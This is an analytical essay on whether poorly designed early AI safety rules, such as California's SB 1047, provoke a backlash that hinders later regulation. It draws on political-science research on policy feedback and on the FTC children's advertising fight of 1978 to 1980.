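# Backlash against poorly designed AI rules and its cost to later safety efforts

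## The argument that a bad early rule harms later ones

AI rules draw opposition from companies that would bear the cost and politicians who doubt the danger, but also criticism from some people who want AI regulated. These critics fear that a clumsy early rule will turn industry, lawmakers and voters against safety regulation in general, and that a better rule will then fail years later, when it is needed more. Backlash here means organised or popular opposition that a rule or proposal sets off and that goes beyond defeating or narrowing that one rule.

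In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic described how a badly designed safety law could turn people against regulation. He was speaking in late 2024, soon after Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. In his scenario, a legislature passes a poorly targeted safety law, and a company hires ten lawyers to fill in the forms and tests something that plainly poses no danger. The people who did the work conclude that the risks are nonsense. After six months of this, a groundswell of opposition leads to "a durable consensus against regulation".

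This was a forecast, because SB 1047 never took effect and no company had to comply with it. Amodei also had a stake in the argument, since he runs a company that such laws would bind. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he responded to the charge of regulatory capture, which means bending rules to suit the firms they cover. He said that it depends on what the regulation contains, and that Anthropic favours proposals that slow the leading companies and spare smaller ones. Still, a company that prefers light rules has an obvious reason to find the backlash argument persuasive.

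### Frontier models, kinds of rule, and preemption

Most of the disputed safety rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers need a measurable proxy for capability and have usually chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law that California passed the year after the veto of SB 1047. The law defines a frontier model as one that is trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. Its heaviest duties fall only on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. SB 1047 used the same compute figure but also required the computing to have cost more than $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*.

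Governments can impose duties on these developers in several ways, and each can be reversed in a different way. A bill, or proposed law, usually needs a majority in both chambers of a legislature and the signature of a president or governor, who may veto it. An agency rule comes from a government body, such as the Federal Trade Commission, that has power over a subject under an existing law. The rule binds companies much as a law does, but the legislature can take the agency's power back. An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the agencies under them. No legislature votes on it, and the next holder of the office can cancel it.

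Congress can preempt, or override, state law by setting a national standard or by forbidding states to regulate something. In 2025 LawAI, a legal research institute, described the case that three legal commentators, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, make for barring state AI laws in favour of a single federal regime. They want uniform rules for a nationwide industry, and Ball and Rozenshtein add that one state may not accept the same level of risk as the country as a whole. LawAI replies that such preferences improve law on average but should give way where they don't. Preemption matters to the backlash argument because one act of Congress can remove a careful state law along with a clumsy one.

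### The links in the chain

Amodei's story has six links, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The early rule is badly designed. The evidence is the text of the rule, set against the risk it is meant to reduce. An overbroad rule burdens much activity that does not pose that risk, and a rule can also miss the risk altogether. Drafters need not be careless for this to happen. Leicht, in *A Moving Target* (2025), an essay by a policy analyst, recounts how the authors of the EU AI Act first aimed at finished applications, then added compute thresholds when general-purpose models arrived. Developers then began to get better results by having models compute for longer while answering, which made training compute a poorer guide.

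2. The rule imposes visible costs or looks foolish. Here the evidence has to be costs that companies actually paid, since opponents can predict any cost they like. Amodei dismissed as "mostly nonsense" several predictions about SB 1047, among them that it would drive companies out of California, when it would have applied to anyone doing business there. Ridicule is a separate route. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), warns of "safety theater", tests that waste time without making anything safer and so make safety laws look silly.

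3. Opponents organise. New money, lobby groups, lawsuits or candidates should appear after the rule, with something to connect them to it. Political scientists call this countermobilization and study it as one kind of policy feedback, the way a law changes the politics that decide its future.

4. The opposition spreads from that rule to safety regulation as such. Arguments of this kind are easy to find. An article in the National Law Review cites a California law on rights in a person's likeness, and a federal law against non-consensual sexual deepfakes, in a case for a moratorium on AI laws generally. Neither law concerns catastrophic risk. But an argument in print is poor evidence that anyone's vote moved. For that one needs people who turned against a second rule because of the first.

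5. The opposition lasts until a better rule is needed. This calls for evidence over years, preferably across a change of government. Amodei's own essays give some reason for doubt. In January 2026 he wrote that the pendulum had swung, and that the opportunities of AI rather than its risks were driving many political decisions. By June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, found policymakers "unusually open to forward-looking actions". A mood that turns in five months is hardly a durable consensus.

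6. The better rule fails, or passes in a weaker form. To show this, someone has to estimate what would have passed had the early rule never existed. The nearest substitutes are lawmakers' own explanations of what they cut and why, and comparisons between similar places with and without the early rule.

A story can be plausible at every step and still unlikely as a whole. To use invented figures, if the first link holds and each of the other five has a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones have, the full sequence happens about one time in six. That might be enough to worry about if the lost rule was an important one, but it is far below the near-certainty with which Amodei told the story.

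### Lobbying, backlash and spillover cost

Much of what people call backlash is ordinary lobbying, in which an affected group tries to defeat or soften a bill. SB 53, California's 2025 law, drew plenty of it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups. The groups thanked the bill's author for earlier amendments and asked only for further changes to the same bill, including 60 days to correct violations and a rule limiting fines to material failures.

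In a backlash, opponents would keep fighting after the bill had passed or failed, perhaps by paying for campaigns against the legislators who voted for it. Even that would not necessarily harm other rules, because a senator can lose a seat over one bill and the next bill can still pass unchanged.

Spillover cost is the support, powers or chances of passage that other or later safety rules lose because of a backlash. Only evidence of spillover cost supports the argument that bad early rules harm later ones. Evidence that lobbying was fierce or that a bill was unpopular doesn't support it, though writers on the subject often offer both.

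Early rules can do harm in other ways that are easy to mistake for spillover. An article in Lawfare argues that legal mistakes are hard to correct, so rules written for older technology end up governing newer technology. This is lock-in, and it predicts nearly the opposite of backlash, because the bad rule survives instead of being repealed along with others. Leicht adds that a mistaken rule can "spend valuable political capital". Legislators have limited time and goodwill for any one subject, and a weak law can use these up without angering anyone.

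### A weak claim and a strong claim

The warning that a bad early rule harms later ones can mean that a rule's design affects how much opposition it meets, or it can make the much stronger claim that early rules lower the total amount of safety achieved.

Dean Ball's change of position fits the weak claim. Ball, an analyst who favours a single federal regime and whom Amodei singled out as a thoughtful sceptic of regulation, opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported the narrower SB 53 in 2025. However, the podcast host Robert Wiblin attributes the change to Ball's being impressed by new "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Both the bill and the technology had changed, so we can't tell from one person's change of mind which mattered more.

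The strong claim needs a sum. Let *E* be the safety gained from the early rule while it lasts. Let *N* be the safety that later rules would have delivered had the early rule never existed, and *B* what they deliver after the backlash. The spillover cost is *N* − *B*. The strong claim is true only if

*E* + *B* < *N*,

or, put another way, only if the spillover cost exceeds everything the early rule achieved. A real spillover cost can therefore exist while the strong claim is false.

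For a bill that dies, *E* is close to zero, so almost nothing offsets any harm to later rules. But *B* can also be higher than *N*. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, and the Assembly committee describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out their recommendations. The failed bill may have made the later law easier to pass.

Modest rules also have a political disadvantage, which the backlash argument tends to leave out. Leicht thinks it is bad politics to call AI the riskiest thing ever to happen and then ask for minimal provisions, because a politician who takes up a large problem wants an equally large solution.

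### Clark's dilemma

This calculation is even harder because nobody knows when the danger will arrive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its policy work, described the difficulty in March 2025 in issue 405 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2025). He begins with measures he had already been advocating: outside testing of AI models, government monitoring of AI's economic effects, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at the leading developers. He calls these "no regret" actions because they are useful whether powerful AI comes in 2030 or 2040.

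Then he asks whether they would be enough if it came at the end of 2026 or in 2027, and answers "almost certainly not". More drastic measures might be, but people may regret them if the forecast is wrong. He gives three examples. Extreme security inside AI companies would make life miserable for staff and slow the work, and after a while the companies might drop it as too onerous. Compulsory testing by outsiders before a model's release would be very costly and could bring what he calls blowback, of which the fight over SB 1047 "felt like a preview". Loud public warnings about a particular misuse might win over policymakers, but if the misuse never came, those who gave the warning would look like Chicken Little, the hen of the children's story who thinks the sky is falling, and the public would take later warnings less seriously. (They might also give somebody the idea.)

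In context, Clark's passage on regret is closer to a case for doing more, although it looks like a case for doing less when quoted by itself. He suspects that his own list is too timid, and he doesn't claim to know what to do about it.

His dilemma complicates the argument's first step. The same testing requirement might be well aimed if dangerous models are a year away and overbroad if they are fifteen years away. Whether an early rule counts as badly designed therefore depends on a forecast, and the rule's opponents mostly don't share its drafters' forecast. Better drafting removes some of the disagreement, but not the part that comes from differing forecasts. False alarms, meanwhile, do damage even when there is no rule.

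### Two rival explanations

When a safety rule fails after an earlier and clumsier one, the clumsy one may have had little to do with it.

The industry might have fought any binding rule, however well drafted. Amodei, who stresses design more than most, partly concedes this near the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that with trillions of dollars a year at stake, "even the simplest measures" struggle. SB 53 is a fair test because it is a transparency law that makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents but does not let the state block a model. The committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association still opposed it, although the committee cautioned that some groups might not have taken late amendments into account. Anthropic, which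 Amodei says had mixed feelings about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53.

If opposition depends on a rule's design, it should shrink as the burden shrinks. But hostility to a narrow bill might be left over from the fight about a broad one. The joint trade-group letter on SB 53 cites its signatories' position on SB 1047, but in support of the point that small firms can also build dangerous models, which is a reason to widen the bill. That reads more like a standing view than resentment over SB 1047. Settling the question would require knowing what the same groups thought of binding rules before 2024.

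Politics may instead have shifted for reasons unconnected with any rule, such as an election, a new technology or a scare. Amodei blames the polarisation of AI safety largely on sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 who demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. If he is right, redrafting the bills would have helped only a little. Events have since pushed towards regulation. In June 2026 Amodei moved from backing transparency laws alone to asking for compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, because of the cybersecurity risk that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had revealed. ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* (2026) points to data centre protests and the fear of losing jobs as reasons why AI now matters more in politics.

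Comparing dates and places helps to separate these causes. If support for regulation fell before the rule appeared, or fell just as far in places that had nothing like it, the rule probably did not cause the decline. Rising public concern can also hide the harm an early rule did, because it may help a later law pass comfortably even if that law is weaker than it would have been without the earlier fight.

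## What political science says about backlash against laws

In a 1935 book on tariffs, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". For the next half century, most political scientists still treated laws as the result of political struggles and seldom as a cause. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) reviewed the research that had begun to correct this and classified the ways a law changes what people want from politics and how much power they have to get it. These effects, called policy feedback, are positive when they build support for the law and negative when they build opposition.

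### How laws acquire defenders

Most of the early research concerned positive feedback. A law that pays people gives them a reason to organise. After Congress made Civil War pensions for Union veterans more generous, the veterans organised and demanded more. A law can also strengthen a group indirectly. Sweden let trade unions run the unemployment funds, which gave workers a reason to join a union, and membership grew.

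Habits and expectations protect a law too, because people arrange their lives around it. Pierson's clearest example is Social Security, the US public pension, which pays today's pensioners out of today's workers' contributions. A switch to private saving would make one generation pay for both its parents' pensions and its own, so Ronald Reagan had little room to restructure the system. Margaret Thatcher could move Britain a long way towards private pensions because the British earnings-related scheme had not yet matured.

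If support takes years to build, a law should be most vulnerable in its early years. In an interview for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik described a study of US federal programmes that supports this. A new programme had about a 1 per cent chance of being terminated outright in each of its first ten years, and about 15 per cent of programmes had ended within twenty. Those that survived the first decade were much more likely to continue unaltered. Most programmes therefore outlast the dispute over their passage.

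### How laws acquire opponents

Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, argued that negative feedback is probably very common, although the literature had emphasised positive feedback. In later work they described three ways a law can undermine itself. An organised group may discover losses it did not foresee when the law passed. Ambitious politicians may play on voters' dislike of losing what they already have. Or dissatisfied people may look for alternatives, and the existing law becomes much easier to abandon once they find a workable one.

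The European Union's support for biofuels led to unforeseen losses of this kind. Farmers, fuel makers and environmental groups all backed the policy at first. Part of this coalition turned against it as people learned how biofuel crops affected food prices and land use, and the EU reduced its support without ending it. The same can happen with any law that hasn't been tried elsewhere, because the groups that will lose from it may not realise this until officials start to apply it.

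Losses do not turn into opposition unless people notice them and know whom to blame. Pierson takes two conditions from Douglas Arnold, a scholar of Congress. The loss must be visible, meaning voters experience something that makes them look for a cause. It must also be traceable, both to a government decision and to a politician they can punish for it. The more steps between the decision and its effect, the weaker the reaction. For example, a manufacturer sees at once how a tariff affects profits, while a shopper who pays more for shoes seldom thinks about trade policy.

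The breadth of a rule also matters. Pierson quotes the political scientist David Vogel on the American regulatory laws of the early 1970s, which applied across many industries. Executives who had never seen themselves as allies recognised their common interests, and they founded or revived organisations that spoke for business as a whole, such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. Such organisations can outlast the laws that provoked them and fight later ones, so they are a plausible way for backlash to spill over. This opposition was already in place when the Federal Trade Commission proposed its children's advertising rule in 1978.

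### Patashnik's theory of backlash

Patashnik, who teaches at Brown University, has done the most to turn these observations into a theory of backlash. In *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, Patashnik (2022) says a backlash occurs when a policy change, or an attempted one, "produces widely noticed resistance". Patashnik (2019), in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, used a stricter definition, which requires the opposition to weaken the policy's supporters and make the policy less likely to take root and expand. Under both definitions, the policy at risk is the one that provoked the resistance, so a backlash need not involve any spillover cost.

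Patashnik (2023) argues in *Countermobilization* that policies provoke backlash by imposing losses, overreaching, or challenging arrangements to which people are strongly attached. Some people mobilise over losses that aren't financial, because they think a policy slights their values or social standing, or helps a group they consider undeserving.

A grievance gives people a motive for backlash, but they also need means and an opportunity, Patashnik said in *How backlash came to define American politics* (2024), an interview on the podcast Trending Globally. Means include money, votes and knowledge of how politics works. The opportunity usually comes from politicians or other groups who see something to gain by taking up the complaint.

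The Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's 2010 health insurance law, had all of these. It required people to buy insurance or pay a tax penalty, and its new standards led insurers to cancel some existing plans. Doctors, hospitals and pensioners were already well organised. The Republican Party was united against the law and could keep fighting it for much longer than an ordinary interest group could. The law's timing made matters worse, because some of its main benefits arrived three or four years after it passed, while several of its burdens were visible at once. Patashnik credits the backlash with helping Republicans gain more than 60 House seats in the 2010 elections. They never repealed the law, and their attempts to do so set off a backlash of their own, but the compulsory insurance rule and several cost controls did not survive.

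Most backlashes mix popular anger with elite manipulation. Patashnik finds that they are "rarely wholly organic or completely contrived". Voters have grievances and can vote politicians out, party leaders decide which grievances to amplify, and interest groups study the details of the law. In the Niskanen interview, he gave interest groups the most weight, at least in determining whether a law survives in the long run, and said that polls taken when a law passes are a poor guide to whether it will last.

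Patashnik thinks backlash has become more widespread, mainly because of polarisation. When one party makes a law its signature achievement and the other unanimously opposes it, the losing party can rally its supporters by attacking the law and has a fair chance of winning the next election and undoing it. Conservatives made no such effort to repeal Medicare, the health programme for the elderly, after it passed in 1965. Patashnik also points to rapid cultural change, which has unsettled some voters, and to the growth of the federal government, which now affects many more groups that could take offence.

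Patashnik's evidence that backlash has spread is a count of 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy between 1960 and 2019 that mention backlash. The highest totals were 171 in 1964 and 131 in 1966, followed by 102 in 2017 and 98 in 2016. In the 1960s the articles were largely about civil rights, and by the 2010s they covered health care, trade, immigration and many other issues. Patashnik calls the count a rough indicator. It depends on how readily journalists use the word "backlash", and one long dispute can produce many articles, so the change in subject matter is more convincing than the change in volume.

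He also studied cases in which a backlash might have been expected but did not occur: federal policy towards air traffic controllers, the bailout of the savings and loan institutions (small banks that specialised in mortgages), and the extension of welfare benefits to people with drug convictions. Pierson's discussion of traceability suggests why the bailout did not provoke a backlash. It cost taxpayers enormous sums, but its legislative history was so tangled that voters could hardly have worked out which politicians to punish. Cases like these matter because a theory based only on laws that provoked a backlash would make backlash look inevitable.

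Mallory SoRelle (2025), a political scientist at Duke University, admires *Countermobilization* in her review but doubts its definition of backlash. She asks whether it includes "run-of-the-mill politics", such as patients complaining about the cost of their insurance plans or interest groups defending their income. Political scientists already expected people who bear concentrated costs to fight them, and calling this backlash adds little. She suggests keeping the word for reactions to a real or perceived loss of status. Her example is North Carolina, where people who campaigned against protections for transgender people stood to lose no money.

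Under SoRelle's definition, a technology company that spends heavily to fight an AI rule because of what compliance would cost isn't engaged in backlash. That seems too narrow here, because a company defending its profits can do just as much damage to later rules as a voter defending a way of life. But she is right that the broad definition makes backlash very easy to find.

### Does the harm reach other laws?

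The Civil War pensions are the best historical example in this literature of a badly run law harming better ones that came later. They built a large and loyal constituency, as the theory of positive feedback predicts, and remained popular with the people they served, but they also became notorious for patronage. Pierson, drawing on the work of the sociologist Theda Skocpol, recounts how middle-class reformers came to see the pensions as a scandal and concluded that the federal government should not be trusted with social spending. This helped to hold back broader federal programmes for decades, until the New Deal of the 1930s.

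But a hated law can also lead to a better one. The British and Swedish poor laws, which gave relief to the destitute on humiliating terms, were so disliked that reformers of every party looked for alternatives, and modern social insurance came partly from that search. Pierson thinks scholars have not explained why experience with a bad policy sometimes discredits a whole field and sometimes leads to improvement. He also warns that politicians may cite past failures to justify what they already wanted to do.

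Car safety is a closer parallel to AI. One of Patashnik's examples is the consumer revolt against the seat-belt interlock of the 1970s, a device that stopped a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up. In 1974 Congress forbade the regulator to require it, and also gave itself a veto over future rules on other restraints, such as airbags. The US Supreme Court described what followed in a 1983 case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. In 1976 the transportation secretary suspended a requirement for airbags or automatic belts, which he considered feasible, because he expected the public to resist them as it had resisted the interlock. His successor restored the requirement the next year and Congress let it stand, but the Reagan administration rescinded it in 1981 to help the car industry. The interlock rule therefore reduced the regulator's independence and probably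 delayed a better rule, although the first delay lasted only until a new administration chose to end it.

Patashnik's example of lasting damage is the cap-and-trade bill of Obama's first term, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Economists liked the bill, but the oil industry, the conservative Tea Party movement and voters worried about electricity prices opposed it, and it never became law. He told Trending Globally that the backlash contributed to the Democrats' defeat in 2010 and "stalled progress for nearly a decade at the federal level". This is the closest parallel in his work to the fear about AI, since the failed bill seems to have hurt the chances of later ones.

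The size of the harm is uncertain, though. Patashnik blames the health law for much of the same election defeat, and once Republicans held the House, a climate law would have struggled whatever people remembered about cap-and-trade. Democrats also learned from the failure. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 subsidized clean energy instead of imposing limits and penalties, which removed much of the public's motive for a backlash, and Patashnik noted in early 2024 that it had provoked no comparable revolt. Better design could not protect the law from a change in who held power, however, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut many of its subsidies short.

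### What voters did in Ontario and Milan

Historical cases can't show what would have happened without the law. A few quantitative studies come closer by comparing people hurt by a policy with similar people who weren't.

In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016), Leah Stokes studied how wind turbines affected voting in Ontario, Canada. The provincial government had promoted wind power and taken much of the control over turbine sites away from local councils, so a community's own politics had less influence on whether it got turbines. Stokes compared places with and without turbines and estimated that the governing party lost between 4 and 10 per cent of the vote near them, with the effect extending about three kilometres. Voters punished the provincial government, which was responsible for the policy, but not the federal government.

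Her result is good evidence that a policy with wide public support can still lose a government votes in the places that bear the burden. It is weaker evidence for spillover. The anger stayed close to the turbines and was directed at the government responsible, which would be surprising if people were turning against environmental policy, or government, in general. But a party that loses enough local contests loses office, and its other policies may then be reversed.

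In *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (2024), Italo Colantone and colleagues studied Milan's ban on older, more polluting cars, which began in 2019, and asked about attitudes as well as votes. The rules drew a somewhat arbitrary line between models, so the researchers could compare owners of banned cars with owners of similar cars that were still allowed. The median loss to an affected owner was €3,750. In the 2019 European Parliament election, affected owners were about 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for Lega, a right-wing populist party that had opposed the ban. Owners who received compensation from local government were no more likely than others to switch to Lega.

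The affected owners objected to bearing an unfair cost, but they did not become more hostile to environmentalism. Still, a party that gained votes from their anger about cars can use its seats to oppose every other green rule, including rules those voters had no objection to. Backlash against one rule can therefore harm others without changing anyone's opinion about regulation, and a poll that asked only about environmental attitudes would miss this effect. The finding on compensation also supports the view that design matters, because the city could have avoided much of the reaction by compensating the owners.

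In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2016), Benjamin Bishin and colleagues tested the common warning that advances in gay rights turn the public against gay people. They used online experiments, in which some participants read about such advances, and natural experiments based on real events. They found no backlash in the public as a whole, in groups already inclined to dislike gays and lesbians, or in people whose psychological traits might make them prone to it.

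This is a reason for caution about the claim that a bad AI law would reduce public support for AI safety. But gay rights cost most of their opponents no money, and the study measured attitudes, not donations, lobbying or lawsuits. Organised opponents can grow much stronger even when average opinion doesn't change. None of the three studies followed a second law to see whether it became harder to pass, so the last step in Amodei's argument remains untested by these methods.

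### Preventing backlash

Patashnik's 2019 article offers eight strategies to people who want a policy to survive. Governments can rely more on taxes that people hardly notice, and can make a programme more redistributive after it has become established. To prepare for what follows the vote on a bill, drafters should estimate the risk of backlash beforehand, allow for the possibility that the policy threatens someone's identity or status, and keep their party's activists content without losing its more doubtful supporters. They can also weaken opponents by cutting off institutional support for groups that depend on government favours, dividing opponents' interests, or winning the support of some politicians from the other party.

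Dividing opponents is the strategy that applies most easily to AI. A law that exempts small developers gives start-ups less reason to join large companies in opposing it, and a law that requires what careful companies already do may win over one or two of them. Support from both parties should help too. In the Niskanen interview, Patashnik cited research finding that Congress more often repeals laws backed by all of one party than laws backed by half of each, even when the number of votes is the same.

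These strategies help a law survive, but they can do so by sacrificing its purpose. Patashnik's example was a plan to reward electric utilities for switching to clean power. He expected the plan to end up rewarding natural gas, a fossil fuel, as well, because the gas industry had powerful advocates and few voters would notice. The equivalent in AI would be a law that avoids a fight by exempting the models that worry its authors. Also, if people don't notice the burdens a safety rule imposes, they may not notice its benefits either, and then nobody will defend it.

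### What the theory predicts for AI

A safety rule for frontier models puts its costs on a handful of very rich companies, which gives them both the motive and the means to fight it. American government gives them many chances to do so, since a company that loses in one state legislature can try Congress, the courts or the next election. The benefits go to everyone and consist of disasters that do not happen. Patashnik has said how hard it is to build a coalition around public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, even when they do a great deal of good. A frontier rule is in a worse position because people have experienced disease but not the disasters the rule is meant to prevent.

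On this theory, organised opposition is very likely and popular opposition much less likely. Voters will seldom notice that a company tested a model for an extra month before releasing it, and any effect on prices will be hard to trace. The public therefore has little reason to attack or defend the rule, so high support for AI regulation in polls would be poor protection against a well-financed campaign.

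With costs this concentrated, the companies may well fight even a carefully drafted rule, but its drafting can affect how many others join them. A rule for AI in hiring, lending and medicine affects employers, banks and hospitals, and may unite them with the developers much as the laws of the 1970s united American business. A rule that interferes with something people use every day, such as one that makes an AI assistant keep demanding proof of age, could provoke a public backlash like the one against the seat-belt interlock. And if one party adopts AI safety as its own cause, the other may find it worthwhile to stir up public anger even if the rule itself provoked none.

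A scandal could reverse the prediction by making the danger visible. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Grossmann (2026) interviews Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, who find that corporate scandals can often mobilise the public against big business, as the financial crisis did. Backlash then favours regulation. For AI, this would require a harm that people could see and trace to a company, and a prevented catastrophe produces no such harm.

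Research on health care suggests a different danger in asking for little to avoid a fight. The political scientist Andrea Campbell describes the demobilising effect of "half solutions". Medicare and Medicaid covered many of the elderly and the poor, the groups that private insurers served worst, and so weakened demand for insurance that covered everyone. A modest AI law could similarly weaken demand for stronger rules if busy legislators conclude that they have dealt with the subject.

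## The FTC's children's advertising rule and Congress's response in 1980

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that acts against "unfair or deceptive" practices in most of the economy. In 1978 it proposed to restrict television advertising to children. In 1980 Congress cut back the agency's powers, and in 1981 the agency dropped the proposal. The FTC was already working on more than a dozen other industry-wide rules when the fight began, on subjects from funerals to hearing aids, so this is an unusual chance to see whether the fight over one rule damaged others.

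### A new power and a loose legal standard

Lawyers disagreed about whether the FTC could write binding rules for whole industries until the Magnuson-Moss Act of January 1975 confirmed that it could. *Reassessing the Mythology of Magnuson-Moss* (Walters 2022) recounts that the Act let the agency define unfair or deceptive practices by rule and seek civil penalties from companies that broke those rules. In return, the agency had to hold hearings with a limited right of cross-examination. The FTC opened 16 rulemaking proceedings in the next 16 months. Michael Pertschuk, the Senate committee lawyer who had done most to get the Act passed, became chairman of the FTC in 1977 and inherited most of these proceedings.

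That year two advocacy groups, Action for Children's Television and the Center for Science in the Public Interest, petitioned the agency to restrict television advertising of sugary foods to children. Action for Children's Television also sought a total ban on commercials in children's programmes, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Children + TV Ads*. The head of the Food and Drug Administration wrote in support of FTC action, and the American Dental Association called for a ban on advertising sugared products on children's television.

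Tracy Westen, then a deputy director at the FTC, took charge of the rulemaking. Westen (2006), in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, recalled what the staff knew when they started. Children saw at least 20,000 commercials a year, about 7,000 of them for sugared products. Psychologists had told the staff that children of three to five thought the characters were real and lived inside the television set. In February 1978 the staff published a 346-page report, which an appeals court judge, MacKinnon, later described mildly as "provocative", and in April the commission opened a formal proceeding on its three main proposals:

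1. Ban all television advertising to children too young to understand that an advertisement is trying to sell them something. The staff initially put the limit at about age eight.
2. Ban television advertising of the sugary foods most likely to cause tooth decay to older children, aged roughly eight to eleven.
3. Require companies that advertised other sugary products to older children, such as soft drinks, to pay for nutritional messages, either within their own advertisements or as separate commercials.

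The FTC could justify a rule by showing either deception or unfairness. Deception was better established and covered misleading omissions as well as false claims. Unfairness was a much looser standard. *Three Rules and a Constitution*, by MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz, traces the standard to a rule on cigarette warnings that the FTC wrote in 1964 and Congress replaced with a milder law. In 1972 the Supreme Court endorsed the tests from that rule, which let the agency consider whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral or unscrupulous, and whether it caused substantial injury to consumers.

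This let the agency act against truthful advertisements, which the second and third proposals required. A ten-year-old usually knows what a commercial is, and a commercial for sweets may contain no false statement. The objection to such commercials was that the child could not weigh the pleasure of eating sweets against tooth decay years later. Foote and Mnookin (1980), in *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade*, criticised the agency for relying mainly on a standard with few precedents, and quoted Pertschuk's conviction that "children's advertising is inherently unfair". Westen remembers the legal case differently, at least for the youngest children. He argues that someone who doesn't know that an advertisement is an advertisement is being deceived, and that this was a key basis of the first proposal. The 1978 staff report argued both unfairness and deception, but deception alone would have supported a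 much smaller rule.

The unfairness theory also had no obvious limit. Pertschuk publicly suggested that the FTC might one day use similar public-policy grounds to act against companies that hired illegal immigrants or cheated on their taxes, or to make repeat polluters put an environmentalist on their boards. This gave companies that had never advertised to children a reason to care about the theory.

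### From ridicule to a shutdown

On 1 March 1978, before the formal proceeding opened, the *Washington Post* published an editorial that accepted the aim of getting children to eat less sugar but called the proposal "a preposterous intervention" that would turn the FTC into "a great national nanny". In *Stoning the National Nanny*, a lecture given after the fight, Pertschuk (1981) explained why the editorial did so much damage. The *Post* was a liberal paper and not a mouthpiece for advertisers, so members of Congress could see from its ridicule that they could attack the rule at little risk. Pertschuk had assumed that few legislators would side with junk food against children. After the editorial, opponents could say they were defending parents.

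The industries raised money on a scale that was new for a fight over an agency rule. Pertschuk and Westen both give a figure of $16 million, which Westen says was a quarter of the FTC's budget. Walters puts the "Stop the FTC" campaign at $30 million. Tom Boggs, a lobbyist and prominent Democratic fundraiser, coordinated 32 companies and associations. Cereal, sugar, sweet and toy makers joined, as did broadcasters and the farmers who grew the wheat for sugared cereals. Cigarette companies did not advertise to children, but they joined because they were convinced they would be next.

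The Association of National Advertisers also sued to have Pertschuk removed from the proceeding, arguing that his public remarks showed he had prejudged it. A federal district judge agreed, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 1979. It held that someone writing a general rule, unlike a judge deciding a case, should be disqualified only for having an unalterably closed mind. Pertschuk withdrew anyway so that the proceeding would look fair, which left four commissioners to decide it.

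Congress had a stronger means of pressure in its control of the FTC's funding. Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, explains that the law authorising the agency's spending had expired in 1977 and that Congress had kept the agency going with temporary measures. Each renewal gave the agency's opponents another chance to restrict it. In autumn 1979 a Senate committee held seven days of hearings at which companies and trade associations under FTC investigation described their grievances. Later that year Congress made the agency's funding conditional on its not completing rules or starting any new activity for thirty days.

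The House and Senate then wrote different bills. By Pertschuk's account, the House bill let either chamber veto any future FTC rule, killed a rule on funeral prices, ended a monopoly case against the Sunkist fruit cooperative and took away the agency's power to challenge trademarks that had become ordinary words. The Senate bill protected children's advertisers, life insurers and the private bodies that set product standards. More industries were preparing their own amendments.

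Supporters of the FTC organised late but with some success. Trade unions, consumer groups and organisations of the elderly formed a coalition that focused on lobbyists and Congress's interference in unfinished cases, so its members did not have to defend every rule. Nearly a hundred newspapers, the *Washington Post* among the first, published editorials criticising Congress. The television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast footage of senators championing one industry after another. President Jimmy Carter promised to veto any bill that would cripple the FTC, and on 24 April 1980 he told the legislators negotiating the final text what he would accept on each issue.

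They conceded most points, but the agency's money ran out before they had finished, and in May the FTC briefly shut down. Newspapers showed its lawyers packing the files of active investigations into boxes. Carter signed the compromise on 28 May.

### What the 1980 Act changed

The Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 gave the agency $225 million over three years and imposed many restrictions on it. The main restrictions varied considerably in how long they lasted.

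| Subject | What the Act did | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Children's advertising | Barred any rule based on unfairness in this proceeding or a substantially similar one | No end date |
| Other advertising | Barred spending on new rulemakings that would treat commercial advertising as unfair | To September 1982 |
| Funerals | Allowed only a rule on price disclosure and a few named abuses, after a new round of comment | To September 1982 |
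| Product standards | Barred rules on private standard-setting under the 1975 power | No end date |
| Insurance | Barred investigations, but allowed studies that a congressional commerce committee requests | No end date |
| Trademarks | Barred spending on cases to cancel a trademark that has become a common word | To September 1982 |
| Farm cooperatives | Barred spending on investigations of conduct already exempt from antitrust law | To September 1982 |
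| All new rules | Let the two chambers of Congress together veto a rule within 90 days | To September 1982 |
| Rulemaking procedure | Required early notice, the text of each proposal and an analysis of its costs and benefits | No end date |

The Act left the children's proceeding formally open. The FTC could still write a rule based on deception, but it first had to publish the proposed text. The Act also strengthened the confidentiality of company documents and required a commissioner to sign every demand for information.

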